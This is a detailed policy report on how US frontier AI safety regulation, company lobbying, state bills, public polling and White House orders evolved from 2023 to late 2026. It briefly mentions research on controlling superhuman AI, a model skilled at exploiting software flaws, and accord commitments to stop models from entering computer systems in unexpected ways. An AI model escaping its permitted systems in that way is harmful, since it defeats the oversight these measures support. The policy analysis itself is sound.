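The counts are rough in other ways. They do not separate the parts of 2024 before and after the election, and they are totals, so they rise when OpenAI publishes more. The count for "policy" is not useful because the word also has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to a program's rule for choosing actions. That count peaked at 143 in 2017, when OpenAI wrote a lot about reinforcement learning. The number of news items OpenAI labeled as being about safety barely changed, from 13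 in 2023 to 10 in 2024 and 11 by the middle of 2025.

Pérez-Urbina scored a collection of texts, including essays by AI executives, for trust in technology, and rated Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, from September 2024, as strongly trusting. Amodei's remarks on Anthropic's safety policy, from late 2023, were the most skeptical in the collection. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was much more hopeful, although Pérez-Urbina found that Amodei tempered the optimism with doubts and with solutions that did not rely on technology.

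Both optimistic essays appeared before the vote, which fits an early change of tone. But the study cannot show that Altman changed, because both of his texts in it date from 2024. Some difference between Amodei's two texts was also inevitable, because he gave the first at a safety summit and wrote the second to describe what could go right.

Altman's other text in the study is his *Washington Post* article of 25 July 2024, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* In it he described a contest between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, and asked for better security, more data centers and power plants, clearer rules on exports and investment, and new international institutions. He did not repeat his call for a domestic licensing agency. He had raised the same theme in his 2023 Senate testimony, where he said that powerful AI must develop "with democratic values in mind" and that American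 leadership was critical, and used this as a reason for the government to set safety rules. A month after the article, Kwon cited the theme in a letter opposing a safety bill.

### Safety work inside the companies

OpenAI's Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a nonprofit board controlled the company and put its safety mission ahead of profit. On 17 November, almost a year before the election, the board dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days, with a largely new board. The old board did not cite a dispute over safety or regulation, so the episode is poor evidence of a policy change. But it did show that directors would struggle to use the power Altman had described.

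The clearer sign came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the same week that Chuck Schumer's group published its roadmap. Together they had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved their team less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's existing computing power. Leike then joined Anthropic, a competitor.

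Yet the following week, at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May, OpenAI and fifteen other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, made their most detailed safety promises to date. They agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The last of these promises was stronger than anything in the White House commitments of 2023.

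The Seoul commitments had no legal force, and each company could choose its own limits. Several companies, including Meta, published their frameworks around the February 2025 deadline, after Trump had taken office. If the election had made them eager to drop safety work, they could easily have started by missing that deadline.

Companies also supported government testing. On 22 October, more than sixty companies and other organizations, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked congressional leaders to make the AI Safety Institute permanent before the end of the year. They argued that doing the institute's work in the United States was a global advantage, the Washington Examiner reports.

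The companies probably supported the institute because it was useful to them and its standards were voluntary. It could provide expert tests and a federal answer to state regulators, but it had no power to stop a release. They could therefore oppose SB 1047 and support the institute without contradicting themselves. The timing might suggest that they feared what Trump would do to the institute, since his odds were rising in October, but in July more than 45 companies and groups had already backed the bill to make it permanent.

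### What changed after the vote

| Company | 2023 | 2024, before the vote | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Proposes licensing or registration | Opposes SB 1047; supports federal rules in general and a voluntary institute | Seeks relief from state laws; rejects government approval before release |
| Anthropic | Proposes testing and auditing | Gives amended SB 1047 guarded approval; calls for legislation | Opposes the ten-year bar on state laws; endorses SB 53 |
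| Microsoft | Supports licensing | Signs the letter for the institute | No return to the licensing proposal |
| Google | Wants existing agencies to regulate | Objects to SB 1047; signs the letter for the institute | Seeks federal preemption |
| Meta | Makes voluntary promises | Objects to SB 1047; joins the Seoul commitments | Publishes its safety framework |

OpenAI's stated position changed most in 2025. In August 2024 Kwon had still named deepfakes and bias in hiring as suitable subjects for state laws. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It tied the request to competition with China and mentioned DeepSeek, whose R1 model had appeared in January.

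On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate again, before the Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. Asked about a European-style system in which developers would need the government's approval, he said it would be "disastrous". Almost two years earlier, he had told Graham that an agency should be able to take OpenAI's license away.

In 2025, Altman rejected the idea of prior approval itself, when he could have said that OpenAI still wanted a federal license. The charitable account of OpenAI's record, that it liked licensing but disliked SB 1047, therefore fails. Altman had changed his view of prior approval, or at least his view of what he should say about it to senators.

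The date of that change is harder to establish. By the summer of 2024 Altman and Kwon had stopped asking for licensing in the documents where it would have been most relevant, but neither had rejected it. The open rejection came after Trump's inauguration, in front of a Republican chairman who disliked regulation. The election may have caused the change, or it may have allowed OpenAI to say openly what it had concluded a year earlier. DeepSeek's release and the growing number of state bills could also have caused it, since both came before the March submission. An internal OpenAI memo on licensing from the first half of 2024 would help decide between these explanations.

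## Lobbying, bills and public opinion measured over time

Sam Altman's two Senate appearances are two years apart, and his views could have changed at any point between them. Counts taken throughout the period can show more closely when a shift happened, and they are harder to cherry-pick than single events. But most of them cover AI in general, including tax software, self-driving cars and fake political advertisements, so a total can keep rising while interest in frontier safety falls.

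### How many organizations lobbied

Federal lobbyists must report every quarter whom they work for and what they lobbied on. OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, searches these reports for "AI" and "artificial intelligence" and counts the organizations behind them. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, does a similar count using reports filed in the House. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, also searched for "autonomous" and "facial recognition". Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, added data centers to the search, which helps explain why they count 594 clients for 2023, compared with 566 in the earlier report.

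The OpenSecrets figure for 2024 covers only part of the year. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article published by ABC News in September 2024, gives 460 organizations for 2023 and 462 for 2024, and describes this as slight growth. But *AI Lobby Expands*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives more than 550 for the first half of 2024, so the lower figure may cover only the first quarter.

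In January 2025 TechCrunch reported OpenSecrets' full-year 2024 count as 648, up from 458 in 2023. TechCrunch called this a 141% increase, but 648 is 141% of 458, so the increase was about 41%. A later OpenSecrets analysis, republished by Truthout as *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, puts the growth at 44%, which doesn't change the trend.

| Year | Organizations (OpenSecrets) | Clients (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Individual lobbyists (Tanglis and O'Grady) | Lobbyist–client pairs (Tanglis and O'Grady) |
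|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 304 | 1,332 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 458 | 594 | 2,210 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 648 | 821 | 3,101 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 774 | 1,024 | 3,570 | 6,110 |

The last column counts a lobbyist once for each client, so one person working for five companies counts five times. TIME (2024) also reports 158 organizations for 2022, but its figure for 2023 is slightly lower, at 451.

All four measures grew fastest in percentage terms in 2023, well before the Senate roadmap of May 2024. The number of organizations nearly tripled by OpenSecrets' count and nearly doubled by Public Citizen's. Percentage growth then slowed, though the number of individual lobbyists rose by 891 in 2024, close to the 878 added in 2023.

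None of these series shows a downturn before or after the election. More organizations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2024 than in all of 2023, so that year's growth was well under way before November. Growth may have paused in early 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a Financial Times count of more than 500 organizations for the first half of that year, about the same as a year earlier. Any pause was short, because the full-year totals for 2025 were higher than those for 2024.

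Cheng and Tanglis found that the number of lobbyists who approached the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. They connect the rise to Biden's executive order, but he signed the order a month into the fourth quarter, and the number had been climbing all year. Some organizations may have been trying to shape the order, while others were probably reacting to ChatGPT or to the talk of regulation that followed it.

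The surge in lobbying came before the roadmap, as it must have if lobbying made federal proposals less ambitious. But lobbyists were also arriving in large numbers before the licensing framework and Biden's order appeared in the autumn of 2023, so any such effect took some months.

### What the counts include

A company that mentions AI in a lobbying report may have no interest in frontier safety. Technology firms accounted for only 20% of the lobbyist–client pairs in 2023, according to Cheng and Tanglis. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 64 lobbyists on AI-related issues that year, four more than Microsoft. Truthout describes a Lockheed Martin report that listed AI in the same entry as hypersonic missiles and the F-35 fighter. Counts of AI lobbyists give the same weight to a lobbyist seeking money for that entry as to one opposing a license for frontier models.

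The search terms also miss some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a report mentioning only "energy infrastructure" may concern data centers. Such omissions would matter more for 2025 than for 2023, because electricity for AI had become a larger issue.

The counts also do not show which side a lobbyist was on. Business interests employed 85% of the AI lobbyists in Public Citizen's 2023 count and 82% in its 2025 count. The methods differ a little, but the business share does not seem to have changed much. Companies had a large advantage in numbers even when Congress was most interested in regulating them.

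### What the companies spent

Spending totals are useful because they can be tied to named companies whose positions are known. Most of the figures below come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and Anthropic's come from TechCrunch.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.7 million |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | $720,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 | $1.7 million |
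| Microsoft | $9 million | $9.5 million |
| Google | $12 million | $12.1 million |
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.2 million |

OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose almost sevenfold, and Fortune (2025) gives a slightly higher total of $1.75 million for 2024. The company employed three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets. The rise fits the view that OpenAI turned against regulation in 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, but these are federal figures and SB 1047 was a California bill. OpenAI had never lobbied the federal government before 2023, so part of the rise came from a young company setting up a Washington operation.

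By comparison, Anthropic gave SB 1047 guarded approval and kept asking for binding rules. Its lobbying spending more than doubled in the same year, so a company's lobbying budget is evidently a poor guide to whether it wants more regulation or less. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives a lower figure for Anthropic's 2023 spending, $210,000, perhaps because it treats payments to outside firms differently.

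The election did not interrupt the rise in Anthropic's lobbying spending either. The Washington Examiner reports that it rose every quarter from the end of 2023 until the last quarter of 2025, when it dipped slightly. The newspaper describes a 511% increase over Trump's second term, but measures it from the first quarter of 2024, when Biden was president. Spending then accelerated. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 and $560,000 a year earlier.

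Companies do not have to divide their lobbying spending by subject, so spending on frontier safety rules could have moved differently from the totals. In its filing for the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed military procurement and AI in health care among its subjects, and OpenAI listed copyright and cloud computing, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

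### What lobbyists told Congress

According to the Associated Press article, most of the lobbyists were trying to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States did not need to copy the European Union's AI Act. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who follows the subject closely, said, "The constant theme is don't do what the EU has done." He had not yet heard anyone defend the European approach.

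The lobbyists mostly used slide presentations and briefing papers to teach members of Congress and their staff, who often knew little about the technology. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told the AP that the industry was "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress wanted to learn. This fits Leicht's later argument that politicians first learned about AI from cautious experts, who then lost their advantage.

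Safety advocates also offered technical help. Varun Krovi, a lobbyist for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for SB 1047, said this built trust because he was not asking for a vote on a bill. But his side was much smaller. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who has campaigned for strict limits on advanced AI, compared academics' position to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert.

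According to the AP, lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign a success, citing the lack of movement on AI legislation. That is weak evidence, because most bills on most subjects fail, and Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law before the campaign began either. To show that lobbying made the difference, we would need some reason to think Congress would otherwise have acted.

Causation may also run the other way. Companies hire lobbyists when they expect rules that could cost them money, so a serious push for regulation tends to produce a surge in lobbying whether or not the lobbying works. This seems to explain at least part of the increase during 2023. Lobbyists also have a reason to claim credit for inaction, since their clients are paying for it.

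Changes to a particular text would be more persuasive evidence than any national count. For example, Scott Wiener removed the proposed state regulator from SB 1047 after Anthropic asked him to, which links a request to a result much more closely. Drafts of the Senate roadmap from before and after a meeting with a company would be equally useful.

### Bills and political attention

Bill counts also rose sharply in 2023. The number of federal AI bills roughly doubled, and Hatz and colleagues cite 191 state bills, 440% more than the year before. The Software Alliance counted almost 700 state bills for 2024. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked more than 1,000 for 2025. These groups probably define AI bills differently, but the increases are too large for that to explain them.

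| Year | Federal AI bills | State AI bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 88 | About 35 |
| 2023 | 181 | 191 |
| 2024 | | Almost 700 |
| 2025 | | More than 1,000 |

The state series shows no reversal. The federal figures end in the peak year of frontier safety policy, so they cannot show whether a decline followed.

Few of the bills that advanced in 2023 had much to do with frontier models. States enacted 14 of that year's 191 AI bills. Hatz and colleagues describe laws on police use of AI, automated profiling and deepfakes in political advertising, and laws setting up groups to study AI. The federal bills that got through committee mostly concerned the government's own use of AI. In 2024, frontier safety bills, including SB 1047, were a very small share of the almost 700 state AI bills.

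The Senate's main licensing proposals are too few to analyze statistically. They did not become obviously less ambitious before the election, but a few senators can put forward a proposal even while most of the chamber is losing interest.

Shifts in political attention are harder to date. Axios reports that AI dominated the technology lobbying agenda in 2024, because of worries about deepfakes and disinformation in an election year and a wish to outcompete China. People can debate both subjects without considering whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon. Attention to severe harm could therefore have fallen in the spring of 2024 without a noticeable drop in overall discussion of AI.

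The change was clearer by the end of 2025. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House's desire to see frontier companies succeed largely drowned out discussion in Washington of how to regulate them, while states took the lead on safety. This is a reporter's judgment, and it compares one year with another, so it can't separate the effect of the election from that of DeepSeek's release in January 2025. A monthly count of hearings and news reports on catastrophic AI risk, counted separately from those on deepfakes and jobs, would be much better evidence.

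### Whether the public stopped worrying

Politicians might have lost interest in frontier safety because voters did. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned, more excited, or equally both. In joint surveys, Gallup and Bentley University have asked whether AI does more harm, more good, or equal amounts of each.

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | More harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) |
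|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | |
| 2022 | 38% | |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |

Pew's measure of public concern about AI jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and then stayed almost level, with later differences small enough to be sampling error. In Pew's data, concern rose during the surge in safety policy, but it did not fall when that policy declined or change direction at the 2024 election.

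In Bentley-Gallup's surveys, the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell by nine points between May 2023 and the spring of 2024, before the Senate roadmap, and did not fall again in 2025. Most of those who changed their answer seem to have chosen the middle one, since the share choosing "equal amounts" of harm and good rose from 50% to 56%. This gives some support to the idea that fears faded as people used the technology and the predicted disasters did not happen.

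The two results can both be right, because someone may decide that AI does as much good as harm and still feel uneasy about its spread. Like the bill counts, the questions don't distinguish frontier risks from job losses or misinformation. A person who stopped fearing a rogue model but started worrying about her job would give Pew the same answer in both years.

Local officials also became more pessimistic about AI during the surge. Hatz and colleagues found that the share expecting AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, while the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% to 22%. Their surveys end in June 2023, so they can't show whether this pessimism lasted.

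Support for regulation remained very broad after the 2024 election. Moore cites a Gallup poll from September 2025 in which 97% of adults wanted AI regulated. Almost nobody opposes rules in the abstract, so this is little evidence of support for a particular law. In the same survey, 80% preferred to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This result is more informative because respondents had to choose, but the question combined frontier safety with privacy, which has long been popular.

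### The polls on SB 1047

The polls on SB 1047 asked about an actual frontier safety bill, but most of them came from organizations that had taken a side.

| Sponsor | Sponsor's position | Date | Result among Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Co-sponsored the bill | Spring 2024 | 77% for requiring companies to test models for safety risks |
| AI Policy Institute | Favors AI regulation | July 2024 | 59% for, 20% against |
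| AI Policy Institute | Favors AI regulation | Early August 2024 | 65% for, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute | Favors AI regulation | Late August 2024 | 70% for, 13% against |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed the bill | August 2024 | 28% for, 46% against |

The wording explains much of the gap. The Chamber told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not follow orders from "state bureaucrats". It also mentioned companies leaving the state, but gave no argument for the bill. The description of the fines was misleading, since the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature had also removed the new agency by the end of August. The Action Fund's question was slanted in the bill's favor, because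 it covered safety testing, which sounds sensible to most people, but left out penalties and a ban on risky releases.

Support rose across the AI Policy Institute's three polls, which come closest to a time series, while opposition in the legislature was growing. The rise may partly reflect differences between the questions, and the polls cover only two months. Still, nothing in them suggests that Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because Californians had turned against it. Most of the Californians polled had probably heard little about the bill before the pollster described it.

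Support of this kind puts little pressure on politicians if voters care more about other issues. Leicht made that point about the polls on AI safety in general, and the industry's election spending is some evidence for it. Moore reports that Leading the Future, a political committee funded largely by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had $125 million for the 2026 elections and had opposed a sponsor of a New York AI safety bill. Most of its advertisements did not mention AI. The committee may have thought that voters would not choose a candidate based on AI policy, or it may have known that its position on AI was unpopular.

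## How long the retreat lasted in Congress, the states and the White House

On some measures the retreat lasted less than a year and a half, whereas it should have lasted all four years of Trump's term if his election alone had caused it. In May 2026 his officials were discussing government reviews of new AI models before release, and that September he signed an accord on model safety with the leaders of six companies. But by early December 2026 Congress had imposed no duties on frontier developers, and the administration had spent much of the year fighting state laws that did.

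### Two defeats for preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures. The ban's central clause, quoted in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (Kohler, 2025), barred states from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating AI models, systems, or automated decision systems". It exempted laws that did not single out AI and laws meant to spread its use. The package passed by 215 votes to 214, but members voted on it as a whole, so the result does not show how many of them wanted the ban.

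Senate Republicans softened the ban by making it a condition for receiving certain federal funds, and later proposed a five-year version. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee backed that compromise and then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should pass its own protections for children and privacy before it blocked the states. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The margin overstates the opposition because supporters of the ban, including Ted Cruz, voted with the majority after the compromise collapsed.

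The ban's opponents were still an unusual group. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and civil liberties organizations. The House Freedom Caucus, a bloc of conservative Republicans, also turned against the ban. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported it and, according to Kohler, so did several of the largest frontier developers, including Meta, Google and OpenAI.

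Steve Scalise, who had ruled out a federal AI license in June 2024, renewed the push for preemption of state AI rules in late 2025 by trying to add it to the annual defense bill. Trump endorsed the effort, but in early December Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes opponents ranging from child-safety groups and AI safety advocates to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. They agreed on little except that Congress should not block state rules without putting strong federal ones in their place.

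Winning the election was not enough for Republicans to extend the retreat to the states, even though they controlled both chambers of Congress throughout. However, most opponents of extending it were defending state laws on subjects such as children's safety, voice cloning and privacy. Although frontier safety was not their main concern, it benefited from their opposition.

After the second defeat, Trump acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's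 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state laws on its own.

The pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The 2024 law covered risky uses of AI, such as in hiring and housing, not frontier safety.

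### What the states kept from 2024

Among later state bills, New York's RAISE Act was the closest to SB 1047, which Gavin Newsom had vetoed. Kohler describes it as modeled on that bill. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

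Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's SB 53. The changes lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on risky releases. She signed the act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. From 1 January 2027, it requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

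In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia wrote a similar bill, HB 286. It covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 1047, and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. They would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

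The Utah letter is some of the clearest evidence that Trump's victory suppressed frontier safety rules. In it, his White House objected to a specific bill, and the recipients belonged to his own party. The letter does not prove that the bill would otherwise have passed, since a committee vote is an early hurdle. The dispute also did not obviously hurt Fiefia politically. In June he defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

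California, New York and Utah all dropped or left out the strictest part of SB 1047, the power to stop a release because a model is too dangerous. They kept the requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. Newsom had accepted this milder design before the White House began fighting state laws by executive order, and New York's Democrats had no obligation to Trump, so Trump cannot be the main reason for it. It looks more like a compromise that governors could defend to the industry.

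Most states were not preoccupied with catastrophe either. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) studied the 18 reports that state AI committees had published and found that they consistently stressed benefits over risks and often discussed the risks briefly and vaguely. A few legislatures with determined sponsors passed the frontier laws.

### The White House changes course

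Early in 2026 the administration still held roughly the position that JD Vance had set out in Paris a year before. In April, Axios reported that Trump officials were pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety and transparency bills.

By early May the same administration was considering a formal government review of new models. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a *New York Times* report that officials were discussing an executive order to set up a working group on oversight, and that a review might resemble Britain's. The newsletter attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but other news reports also name Mythos as a trigger.

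Officials went further with Mythos than Biden's order had allowed for any model. Anthropic had given about 50 companies access to Mythos and wanted to raise the number to 120. The White House opposed the expansion on security grounds, but had no licensing law to enforce that view. At the time, the administration was also in court defending its attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

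That week Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models through CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute. xAI was not one of the companies that signed up to help the institute under Biden. The testing body still existed when officials wanted it, which supports Leicht's case for building institutions first.

### One order, cancelled and then signed

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May 2026, with technology executives present, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

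Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) reports that the draft order would have invited developers to give the government their most capable models between 14 and 90 days before release. TAG24's *Trump calls off signing of AI executive order* (2026) describes a split inside the administration. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted safeguards against models that could be used to attack banks, while David Sacks, who had recently left his post as Trump's AI adviser, opposed regulation. The companies were asking for a shorter review period.

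Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. It asks companies to share new models for up to 30 days before wider release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). It expressly bars any interpretation that would make this early access a licensing or clearance requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework.

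The companies had pushed for a shorter review period, and the maximum fell from 90 days to 30. Lobbying seems to have shaped the order's terms, though it did not stop the order. The China argument delayed it by less than two weeks.

Cameron calls the order a fundamental shift from Trump's earlier approach, but describes Biden's safety policy as voluntary too, which overlooks Biden's compulsory reporting rule. Companies can refuse to cooperate under Trump's order, although those that cooperate may reveal more than Biden's rule required.

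Trump had restored part of the safety work without conceding that he had been wrong to cancel it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still presents the policy as a break with Biden. Its opening section credits the administration with "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that its predecessor had placed on developers.

### The September accord

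On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on frontier models. The same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order puts no obligations on private parties, but that voluntary commitments like those in the accord can eventually influence what counts as reasonable conduct.

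The administration set dates for the accord at a meeting on 3 December with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company was to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

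The accord is more specific than the promises seven companies made to Biden in July 2023, because it includes outside auditors and fixed dates. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, and some of the companies that fought it have now agreed to auditors voluntarily. A company that misses the deadline will face embarrassment, but the accord sets no penalty.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
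| May 2025 | House passes a ten-year ban on state AI rules | Would block state duties |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate strips the ban, 99–1 | Leaves states free to act |
| Early December 2025 | Scalise gives up on preemption in the defense bill | Leaves states free to act |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Puts pressure on state duties |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs the RAISE Act | Adds state duties from 2027 |
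| 12 February 2026 | White House opposes Utah's HB 286 | Helps to stop state duties |
| Early May 2026 | Officials discuss model reviews; three companies offer early access | Adds testing capacity |
| 21 May 2026 | Trump cancels the signing of the frontier order | Delays voluntary reviews |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs a revised order | Starts voluntary reviews, rules out licensing |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies sign the accord | Adds voluntary audits |
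| **3 November 2026** | **MIDTERM ELECTIONS: Democrats win both chambers** | |
| 3 December 2026 | White House and companies set dates for the accord | Adds deadlines without penalties |

### Congress before and after the midterms

The House's position on frontier AI also changed before the midterms. In 2024 Jay Obernolte planned only basic bills. On 4 June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

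Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, Fiefia among them, signed a letter against the freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On 23 July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding new duties for them on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Congress did not pass it before the elections. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

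Democrats won both chambers on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers heavily influenced their vote. They interpret the result as an apparent mandate for AI policy.

Frontier safety probably contributed little to that result. Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026) reports exit polls in which nearly nine in ten voters called the cost of living a crucial or major factor. The Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* names high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption as the main frustrations. The NBC question also combined AI with data centers, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), candidates in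 both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters could care about these issues without having thought about biological weapons or uncontrolled models.

Even so, the proposals that followed were more ambitious. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) presents this as another setback for the industry. Trahan also wanted audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

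More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked that the government be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. This request is close to the licensing proposals of 2023, though it came from outside Congress. Trump has promised to veto the Democrats' legislation, so binding federal duties may be delayed even if both chambers support them.

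### The companies in 2026

Companies also changed their positions. During the preemption fight of late 2025, Nathan Leamer endorsed a federal framework that, in Transformer's view, the industry's allies would have found too broad six months earlier. Leamer runs an organization financed by Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

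OpenAI's call went beyond the voluntary cooperation it had offered in March 2025 and was closer to Jason Kwon's 2024 argument for federal rules. A national law could also spare OpenAI from complying with different rules in California, New York and Illinois, so it would have reason to make the same request whether it was acting out of self-interest or fear of dangerous models. Anthropic had asked for legislation throughout, but mostly for disclosure, which demands less of developers than controlling their pace.

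### What officials said moved them

Officials gave cyberattacks as their main reason for the federal turn. They talked repeatedly about Mythos, and the banking industry shared their concern. The June order covers models above a certain level of cyber capability, so it would not obviously cover a model that was dangerous mainly because it could help someone design a pathogen. In the September accord, the companies promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which added a concern about AI agents acting on their own to the concern about criminals using them.

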